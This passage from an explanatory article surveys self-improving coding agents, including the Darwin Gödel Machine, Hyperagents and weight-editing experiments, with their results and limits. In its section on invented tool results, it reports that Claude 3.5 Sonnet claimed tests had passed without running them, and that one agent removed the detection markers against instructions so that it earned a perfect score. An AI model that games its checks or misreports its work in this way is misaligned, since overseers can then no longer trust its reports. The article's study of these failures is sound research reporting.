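3. Edit the code. The parent receives this description as a programming task and makes the change to its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
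4. Test the child in stages. It first gets 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and is among the two best agents in the archive, it gets another 140.
5. Keep the child if it still works. Any child that runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The weight that determines an agent's chance of becoming a parent is

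$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is how many working children it has. The system divides each weight by the total to get a probability. With three agents in the archive, the chances might be:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
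| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system has already tried four changes to it, so B is more likely to be picked next. Even C has about a one in nine chance of being picked.

The parent writes a separate new version, as Claude Code does, and doesn't alter its own instructions as it runs. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, comes closer to self-modifying code in the strict sense. According to Ren and colleagues, it uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program while it is running.

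### What stays fixed

The agent can edit its tools, its prompts and the loop that controls how it works on a task. It can't change the model's weights, the benchmarks, or the code that maintains the archive and selects parents. The diagnosis by o1 also happens outside the agent.

The goal and the acceptance rule therefore stay the same for the whole run. The improvement procedure changes only in step 3, where a parent with better tools may edit its own code better. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that improves at programming tasks also improves at editing its own code, since that is a programming task. They kept the rest of the procedure fixed to save computing power. A later system, Hyperagents, makes more of it editable.

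The agent has no access to a task's hidden tests while working on the task. But o1 receives them when it diagnoses a failure, so information about the tests could reach the agent through the change o1 suggests. The prompt tells o1 to propose only improvements that would help with any project. Zhang and colleagues also read the logs and code changes, and found no sign that an agent had stored answers to particular tests. Stored answers are fairly easy to recognise, though, and it would be harder to spot a change that helps only with projects organised like the ones in the benchmark.

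### Results and cost

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% of tasks solved. The agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to solve tasks and to edit their code. The best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked by April 2025 scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, so the system roughly matched a good human design. It was still behind the best commercial agents.

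Those 200 tasks come from only three Python projects, and 153 come from just one, the web framework Django. An agent that solves half of them might do better or worse on a different kind of program.

The second benchmark, Polyglot, has exercises in six programming languages, most of which involve writing a single file. Here OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises while Claude made the edits. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, well above that of Aider, a popular agent whose developers had been testing it on Polyglot for over a year.

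Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might have made:

- The agent could view part of a file by line number.
- It could replace a particular piece of text without rewriting the file.
- It made several attempts at a task and asked a model to pick the best.
- It took earlier attempts into account when making a new one.

The text replacement tool works only if the old text appears exactly once in the file. If it appears twice, the tool reports an error and leaves the file unchanged, because either copy could be the intended one. The agent that added this tool also wrote tests for it, including one for repeated text. Many later agents descend from that agent.

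A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and roughly 41 of the 80 child agents worked well enough to be tested on that many, which comes to more than $14,000. Most of the money therefore seems to have been spent on testing the changes rather than writing them. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5.

### Does editing itself help?

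The improvement could have come simply from trying 80 changes and keeping the best. To find out, Zhang and colleagues ran three other versions of the system:

| Version | How it makes a new agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | An agent from the archive edits itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement | The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
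| Best scorer only | The agent with the highest score edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The newest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system hardly improved, because one bad edit weakened every later agent and there was no earlier version to go back to. In the full system, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have ended that lineage at round 4.

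The version without self-improvement is the most direct test of whether self-editing helps an agent. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on both benchmarks. Only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full one, which suggests that the improved agents also made fewer damaging edits.

But on SWE-bench, a run without self-improvement and a run without an archive each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. Another $12,000 of attempts might have closed some of the gap. The starting agent also had the crude file editor, so much of the benefit could have come from replacing that editor once. The results don't establish that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

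### Trying the agents elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues also took the best agent from each run and tested it with models or tasks that the run hadn't used.

| Best agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench run | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
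| Polyglot run | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot, although the run used no Polyglot tasks. This is good evidence that some of its changes were useful for programming in general. In a separate test, an agent developed only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one developed on all the languages.

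The Polyglot agent's changes carried over less well. It gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, which could easily be luck on 200 tasks. With either Claude model, it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by little more than a point, compared with 16.5 points with o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the changes may have mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

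### An agent that always builds on its best version

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, had published a similar system a month earlier. It also keeps an archive, but the version with the highest score always makes the next one. That score, U, combines success with cost and speed:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

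Here p is the benchmark score, c is the cost in dollars per task and t is the time in seconds. A version that scores 0.5, costs $2 and takes 120 seconds gets 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. One that scores 0.6 but costs $4 and takes 180 seconds gets 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the system would build on the less accurate version. A timeout halves the score for that task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine went from solving 17% of a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified to solving 53% in 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. The agent gave itself better ways to edit files and a tool for finding where a program defines a function or variable.

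When Robeyns and colleagues tried the same method on difficult mathematics and science questions, it hardly helped. The o3-mini model alone scored 87% and 79% on the two sets of questions, while the full starting agent averaged 76%. The researchers suspect that the agent's added instructions about how to reason interrupted reasoning that the model already did well.

The coding scores also varied between rounds. From round 9 to round 15, they were 47%, 46%, 44%, 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. The 27% may reflect a harmful edit. The other six scores average 47.5%, and an agent with a true success rate of 47.5% would often score between 40% and 55% on 50 tasks. The version that scored 53% may therefore be no better than one that scored 44%, yet the system would be more likely to build on the higher-scoring version if cost and speed were equal.

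### The best of 80 scores

Suppose a system makes 80 changes to an agent and none of them has any effect. All 80 agents have a true success rate of 40%, and the system tests each one on 200 tasks. If the results on different tasks are independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. Most agents will score between 36.5% and 43.5%, but a few will be luckier. Each agent has roughly a 1 in 80 chance of scoring 48% or more, so the best of the 80 will typically score about 48%. Someone who looked only at the best score would report an improvement of 8 points, although every agent is the same.

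Testing the winner on 200 fresh tasks would expose the mistake. The agent would probably score close to 40%, because its luck on the first set has no effect on the second. Rerunning the original 200 tasks would also remove some of the luck, but it wouldn't show whether an agent's changes suit only those tasks. An agent with a tool that works only on Django would still score high on the rerun, even though it would do worse on tasks from other projects.

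Luck of this size can't explain the whole improvement on SWE-bench, so the agents did get better at those tasks. If all 80 had stayed at the original 20%, the best would have scored about 27%, far below 50%. But 50.0% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest score among the 80 agents.

In the real run, only the most promising agents took all 200 tasks, including the 60 used to select them. If luck raised an agent's score on those 60 tasks by 8 points, it would raise the final score by 8 × 60/200 = 2.4 points. The agents also took the same tasks and shared much of their code, so their results weren't independent, which could reduce the effect of luck.

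The Polyglot results suggest how much a selected agent's score can fall on a wider set of tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%, so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy for it. The measured gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. It might have shrunk further on entirely new tasks, since the full benchmark includes the original 50.

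Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot run and got an average best score of 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is good evidence that the method regularly finds an agent that scores about 40% on those 50 tasks. Luck still affects the average, because each run's result is again the score of its best agent.

The same caution applies to differences between versions of the system. On SWE-bench, the full system beat the version that always builds on the best scorer by 10.3 points. Even if both final agents were tested on all 200 tasks, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points, and each version had only one reported run. The archive probably helps, but these runs aren't enough to establish how much.

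### A perfect score without fixing the fault

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it hadn't. In one log, it listed six tests and reported that all had passed, but it had never run them. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Clune's laboratory, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented results then became part of the model's context, so the model went on as if its code had passed.

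Zhang and colleagues started a separate run to see whether the system could fix this. They used three tasks to score each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided inventing tool results. To detect invented results, they had the agent's code add special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the model wrote those markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2.0 through real improvements. Its line of agents had first improved the records of tool use, then tried methods such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the markers that the check needed to detect invented results, so the model could still make up results without being detected.

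The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it didn't prevent the gaming, because the check relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit. Eurisko's heuristic H59 had gained credit through a similar weakness. A safer design would record tool use in a separate program that the agent can't write to.

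The researchers noticed the problem by reading the agent's changes, all of which the archive preserves. This is practical when two changes lead to a suspicious perfect score, but it would be harder if a small gain from cheating were spread over hundreds of agents.

Who supplies the tests also matters. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that tampered benchmarks can leave lasting flaws in self-modifying agents.

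### Better code or a better agent?

Suppose an agent fixes a fault in a calendar program, passes the tests, and saves a lesson for later: "When dates are wrong, check the time zone first." The passing tests are evidence that the repair works, but they don't show whether the lesson is useful. Following it might waste time on the next 50 date faults. A failed repair could still produce a useful lesson.

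Zhou and colleagues make this distinction in their August 2026 survey of coding agents that learn from experience. A passed test supports the code that the agent wrote, under the conditions that the test checked. To establish that the agent itself has improved, someone has to find that the retained change helps with later work. The survey counts a coding agent as self-evolving only if it meets four conditions:

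- It changes a reusable part of itself, such as a tool or its memory.
- The change comes from its experience of programming.
- It uses the changed part again later.
- Its later work becomes more capable, reliable or efficient as a result.

AlphaEvolve doesn't meet the first condition because it works on a separate program. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly meets the first three. The best evidence that it meets the fourth is the SWE-bench agent's success on Polyglot, where it tried new tasks using the same model as the starting agent.

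Even that comparison doesn't account for the fact that the improved agents used more computing per task, partly because some of them made several attempts. Picking the best of three attempts may help an agent solve more tasks, but it might also help the original agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting costs and regressions along with the gains.

### Good agents with poor descendants

An agent can also be better at programming without being a better starting point for further changes. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own benchmark score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. They call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch", where metaproductivity means the potential for self-improvement.

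For example, two agents might have these scores:

| Agent | Own score | Its children's scores | Children's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 40%, 42%, 41% | 41% |
| B | 38% | 46%, 49%, 43% | 46% |

A system that builds on the highest scorer would choose agent A and might never create agent B's children. A might have raised its score by making five attempts at every task, which leaves its code long and hard to change. B might have reorganised its tools, which helped it solve few extra tasks at first but made later improvements easier to add.

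This finding weakens an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, that agents that do better on programming tasks are also better at improving themselves. The system partly allows for exceptions, since every agent in its archive has some chance of becoming a parent, but its formula for choosing parents still favours high scores.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead evaluates an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor together with its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* defines a measure that combines the benchmark scores of an agent's descendants, and proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions.

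Nobody knows the true value, because it depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from the ones it has already made. The estimate is weak for a new agent with no children, but it can become more reliable as the agent gains descendants. Ten descendants tested on 20 tasks each provide 200 results, compared with 20 from testing only the agent itself on 20 tasks.

The measure still depends on the benchmark. If several descendants share a trick that raises their scores without improving their work, their ancestor will look promising too. People also designed the new measure and added it to the selection code, so the agents didn't make this improvement to the procedure themselves.

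### Where these agents stand now

Several newer generations have since replaced the models behind the 2025 scores, so the 50% score on SWE-bench is a poor guide to what a self-editing agent could do today. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after the audit described earlier.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine improved on earlier self-editing agents on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and used less processor time. Its developers ran the search with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, then tested the best agent with the stronger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another set of SWE-bench tasks. The agent matched the best human-designed agents whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the Darwin Gödel Machine's model tests, because both the model and the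 set of tasks changed.

Other researchers have changed when the editing happens. Live-SWE-agent, which Ren and colleagues also describe, modifies its scaffold while working on a task, mainly by making new tools. It can respond to a problem immediately but has less evidence about whether a tool will be useful again. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, the survey by Zhou and colleagues, describes a general trade-off in which waiting allows more testing but delays any benefit. Researchers also continue to work on families of agents, as in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which develops coding agents through "comparative evolution".

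Better models may leave less for these systems to improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on existing coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds. They still expect advanced tools, external memory and parallel attempts to matter for harder tasks, because a model's weights alone can't provide them. A stronger model could also write better edits, so the search might need fewer attempts. To test whether the search still helps, researchers would need to run it again with a current model, give the unmodified agent an equal budget, and compare the two on tasks that neither had used.

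## Hyperagents, which also edit the procedure that improves them

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own tools, but not the step for choosing what to improve. Before each edit, OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed a failure by following a prompt that the researchers had written, and this prompt stayed the same even as the agent improved.

This works reasonably well for a coding agent, because editing its own code is a coding task. Other skills carry over less well. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry, which wouldn't necessarily help it modify its own code.

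Researchers could add a second program to improve the diagnosis step, but that program would itself stay fixed unless a third improved it. The alternative is an improvement procedure that can edit itself.

### An improver that works on its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave an early example, the STOP system mentioned earlier. Its improver asks a language model for several new versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores best. The score of an improver I is the average score of the programs it returns:

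$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L))$$

D is a set of practice tasks, each with a starting solution s and a scoring function u, and L is the language model. An improver is also a piece of code with a score, so STOP can run it on itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The main practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each string's label depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, although individual runs could get worse between rounds.

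With GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Mixtral, another weaker model, also got worse, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its strategies, replacing random pieces of text in the code, did less damage to a short puzzle solution than to the longer improver. GPT-3.5 had started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% compared with 61%, so its early scores did not indicate that it would be worse at improving the improver.

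Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all of them without further changes. On one task, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. The smallest gain, from 20.6% to 22.1%, was on assigning facilities to locations.

STOP couldn't change the model, the practice tasks or the scoring function. An early version of the scoring function gave an accuracy of over 1,000% when a program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape.

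### One program with two agents

Researchers at Meta, the University of British Columbia and other institutions released Hyperagents in March 2026. The team included Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Hyperagents keeps that system's archive and staged testing.

A hyperagent is a Python program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper. The meta agent edits the program. Since both parts are in the same folder of code, the meta agent can edit itself as well as the task agent.

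Both parts start out simple. The task agent makes a single call to a language model. The meta agent can run commands and edit files, and its main instruction is to "modify any part of the codebase". It also receives the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left.

A round works much as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the parent's meta agent decides what to change and can change any part of the program. If the parent improved its own way of making edits, the child inherits that method and can use it or change it again when it becomes a parent.

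### Results on three kinds of task

In the paper-review task, an agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In the robot task, the agent writes a reward function, a short program that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements. The robot then learns by trial and error to increase that score.

The agents practised making the robot walk forward, but the final test was to get its body as high as possible. A reward function that simply rewards height teaches the robot to stand tall, which scores 0.348. Jumping gets the body higher, but the robot has to crouch first, so the function has to reward a movement that temporarily lowers the robot's body.

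These are the median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full Hyperagents system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with its prompt rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than either version with a part disabled. In one of those versions, the original meta agent made every edit, but the system could still change the task agent and keep good results. The full system's advantage over that version is therefore evidence that the later meta agents were better at making edits.

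The Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt was about coding, so its low scores here are unsurprising. It did much better once the researchers rewrote the prompt for these tasks. Hyperagents had higher median scores than this customised version, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The results suggest that Hyperagents can replace a person customising the prompt for each subject, but don't establish that Hyperagents does it better.

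The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review also overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so even a correct judgement would have scored zero. One later agent accepted 99% of the papers and was correct 49% of the time, so an agent could score about half by giving every paper the same answer in the right format. The gain from about 0.5 to 0.710 is more informative.

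A human-designed reviewer from an earlier system scored 0.630. Several of the best hyperagents beat it, but the 95% confidence interval for their median was 0.590 to 0.750, which includes 0.630. The task also measures only agreement with past decisions, so a high score doesn't mean an agent would write useful reviews.

On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 over 80 rounds, using the same models as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had improved from 0.142 to 0.307. Hyperagents made a similar gain without a prompt designed for coding.

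### A score tracker and a memory

Zhang and colleagues read the meta agents' edits to see how the agents had changed the improvement procedure. One meta agent added a performance tracker, which records each new version's score and calculates a trend: the average of the latest five scores minus the average of the five before them. If the average rose from 0.57 to 0.61, for example, the trend would be +0.04. Averaging reduces the effect of a single lucky score, compared with looking only at the newest version.

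Another change was a memory file, where the meta agent could save conclusions for later rounds. In one run, its notes described version 55 as right about 63% of papers but too harsh, accepting only 25%. Version 64 was right about 61% and more balanced. Version 66 accepted 94% and was right about only 52%, which the meta agent attributed to over-correction in the previous edit. It planned to combine version 55's critical approach with version 64's balance, and wrote explicit grounds for rejecting a paper.

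Both features change how the system produces its next version. Nobody asked for a tracker or a memory, but the researchers had given the meta agent access to past results, and programmers commonly build such tools. Zhang and colleagues credit features like these with much of the later improvement, but they base that judgement on reading the code. To measure what the memory contributed, someone would have to remove it from an evolved meta agent and run the agent again.

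### How to test an improver

A higher final score doesn't show which part of a system got better. The fair comparison described earlier gives the original and evolved improvers the same starting agent, task and budget. If the original improver raises the agent's score from 20% to 35% and the evolved one raises it to 50%, the evolved improver did better in that test.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) sets out the same requirements and includes the resources used to find and test changes in the budget. The task should also be new. Otherwise, the evolved improver might do well because its notes already contain useful facts about the task.

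Zhang and colleagues measured an improver by the gain it achieved in k attempts:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A'}\,\text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

A is the starting task agent, and A′ is any agent that the meta agent produces from it. The researchers kept the meta agent fixed during the test, so it couldn't improve itself further. They selected the best new agent on validation tasks, then measured its gain on separate test tasks.

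The new task was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robots. They chose agents whose descendants had improved most, rather than the highest scorers, and gave less credit to improvements that took more generations. After 50 attempts at the grading task, the transferred hyperagents had produced a median gain of 0.630, compared with zero for the original meta agent.

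This test transferred the task agent and the meta agent together, so the task agent might have helped by containing code that was easier to adapt to grading. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) makes the general point that evidence about what a system produces can't replace evidence about the process that produced it.

In a November revision, Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They removed the inherited edits to one part and kept the edits to the other:

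| What they transferred | Gain in each of the five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agent produced a large gain in all five runs, even when it started with the original task agent. This is good evidence that it had become better at improving agents and that its new methods weren't limited to papers and robots.

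Two details make the size of the gain harder to interpret. The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.62 came from fixing that. The researchers also acknowledge that they matched the number of attempts but not the amount of computing. An evolved meta agent could make more model calls in each attempt, up to a time limit, and the original might have done better with the same number of calls.

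A longer experiment suggests that transferred hyperagents mostly saved time, since the original system developed its own way to reach about the same score. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 rounds on the grading task, this time letting the meta agents keep changing. Runs that started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640, and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

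Improvement was also harder when the starting agent was already good. The researchers gave a transferred meta agent a grader to improve, one that experts had designed for this benchmark. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions but worse at recognising fully correct ones.

*RecurSciBench* (2026), an outside test, found less benefit. It compares agents before and after self-improvement on 20 scientific research tasks. Only two of the six evolved versions of Hyperagents improved overall. Across all four systems tested, changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and every evolved version got worse on at least eight tasks. These results don't contradict the transfer result, because the benchmark tests how well the evolved agents do research, not how well they improve other agents.

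### What remained outside the agent's reach

The meta agent could edit the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow of both agents, and decide how often they called the model. In the main experiments, it couldn't change:

- the language model
- the tasks and their correct answers
- the evaluator
- the number of rounds, or the time limit for each one
- the rule for choosing parents.

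The goal was therefore fixed, and so was the rule for selecting parents, which was the main way that scores influenced later versions. The archive kept every program that worked, but the rule favoured those with high scores.

Zhang and colleagues opened one of these parts in a separate experiment. They began by choosing parents at random and let the agents rewrite the selection code, with the newest agent's version choosing the next parents. In every run, the agents soon wrote a form of "upper confidence bound" selection, a standard method that adds a bonus to options that have had few trials. The bonus was

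$$w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

where n is the number of children an agent has, N is the total number of children and w sets the size of the bonus. Suppose N is 50 and w is 0.1. An agent with a score of 0.60 and nine children gets a bonus of about 0.06, for a total of 0.66. An agent with a score of 0.50 and no children gets a bonus of about 0.20, for a total of 0.70, so the system tries the second agent next.

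The average score on the paper and robot tests reached 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with selection code that the agents could edit, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The agents had rediscovered a well-known method and added to it, but the researchers thought the additions made the selection code complicated and sensitive. The agents couldn't edit the evaluator in any experiment.

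### Does the improvement speed up?

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in a September survey that shares its main title with Chen, Wang and Qu's. They conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies don't establish that self-improvement can continue without restriction or reliably accelerate. The survey hasn't yet been peer reviewed. Zhang and colleagues make a similar concession in the revised *Hyperagents* paper, and report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

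To show acceleration, researchers would have to test a series of improvers, each produced by the one before. If three successive improvers, each given the same starting agent and budget, raised the agent's score by 5, 7 and 10 points, the margin between one improver and the next would be growing, from 2 points to 3. With gains of 5, 7 and 7.5 points, each improver would still be better than the last, but by a shrinking margin. Wu and colleagues identify several obstacles to continued progress, including poor feedback, a lack of independent checks, and changes that interfere with one another.

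*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports results for another system that rewrites its improver. Starting from the same agent with the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. The researchers also followed the system over five longer periods of improvement. With the original improver, gains fell to 1.5 points or less in the fourth period. Rewriting the improver raised the final score but delayed that slowdown by only one period.

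## Language models that edit their own weights

Hyperagents can rewrite their own prompts, tools and editing methods, but like the Darwin Gödel Machine, they run on a model whose weights are frozen. The weights are a deeper layer than the scaffold because they determine how the model responds to whatever the scaffold sends it. If an engineer removes "ask before deleting a folder" from a prompt, the model may still ask, because training has made it cautious about deleting things.

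Weights are also much harder to read than a prompt. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify what it does with every possible input. But the weights are numbers such as −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191, and according to the Hindustan Times, even a specialist would struggle to tell from them what sort of model they belong to. This is because, as t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains, each neuron in most networks connects to every neuron in the neighbouring layers, so training spreads even a simple concept across many connections. One neuron can also help represent several concepts. An engineer therefore can't look up a single line that makes a model refuse to help with a burglary.

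### Models that write their own training data

In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later designed the Gödel machine, proposed a thought experiment about a neural network that could learn to change its own weights. Synced's *Toward Self-Improving Neural Networks* (2022) reports on a version that his team built almost three decades later. The network, which wasn't a language model, produced numbers as it ran, and a fixed formula turned them into changes to its weights. It did better than a copy with self-modification switched off at learning from a few examples and at playing several games.

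In June 2025, researchers at MIT released SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), in which a language model writes its own training data. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial que puede escribir su propio código para mejorar* (2025) describes how the model reads new information and writes a "self-edit", which can restate the information in several ways or choose settings for the training. Ordinary training on the self-edit then changes the model's weights. For example, if the model reads a notice that a library closes on Mondays, it might write "You can't borrow a book there on a Monday" and "The library's week starts on Tuesday". After training on these sentences, it may be able to answer questions about the library without seeing the notice.

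The model first has to learn which self-edits are useful. SEAL tries out its self-edits, measures how well the updated model performs, and uses the result as a reward. El Español reports a success rate of 72.5% on tasks with only a few examples. This was better than putting the examples in the prompt or using self-edits from a model that hadn't been trained this way.

When SEAL updated itself repeatedly, its performance on earlier tasks fell because the new updates overwrote some of what it had learned. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Unlike a program, which can save new information in a separate file, a network stores it by adjusting weights that it also uses for other things.

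SEAL's model chooses what to train on, but as Fan and colleagues point out, gradient descent still determines the new weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported that a language model could improve a network without gradient descent. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to improve the mathematical ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller Alibaba model with about 800 million weights.

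Qwen often got stuck repeating itself, a problem its documentation warns about. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that 85 of Qwen's first 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Astra could run Python code on the weights and try the model on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. It read some of Qwen's answers, then wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition. It used these to calculate a pattern of network activity associated with repetition, then changed weights in layers 15 and 19 to weaken that pattern. The session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian outlet Инк.

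Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Most of the gain came from ending the repetition. Before the edit, Qwen finished only about 7% of its mathematics answers, so its score was bound to be low however well it could reason. The edit raised that share to about 67%.

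The researchers then had Astra try to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%, or about four or five more problems out of 500. The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one local fault that a small edit could remove. The edit to Qwen let it use an ability it already had, but Astra found no similar edit that would give Gemma a new ability.

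### What the critics found

The MIT report also described experiments in which Astra read raw weights without any tools. In one, it looked at 17,253 weights and correctly identified the game the network had learned to play. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objected that the report's summary made it sound as if Astra had repaired Qwen the same way. To repair Qwen, Astra wrote programs and ran experiments, as a human researcher would.

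Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, found the report's eight experiments uneven, with some resting on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers about toy networks. He praised the MIT team for releasing complete logs of every reported experiment, which let others check them.

Two weeks later, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Diego examined the Qwen result in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. They showed that Astra's edit was equivalent to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a network's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs. They improved the edit further by training the part that determines how hard to push. They also noted that Astra's prompt had mentioned repetition as a possible problem, but not how to fix it. Astra did contribute one good idea, using short invented texts,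 which gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real answers did.

Their work supports the result but isn't an independent replication, because they studied the edit Astra had made rather than having another model search for one. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people. Astra also worked on models thousands of times smaller than itself, so its success didn't show that a model could understand its own weights.

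### Giving a model its own weights

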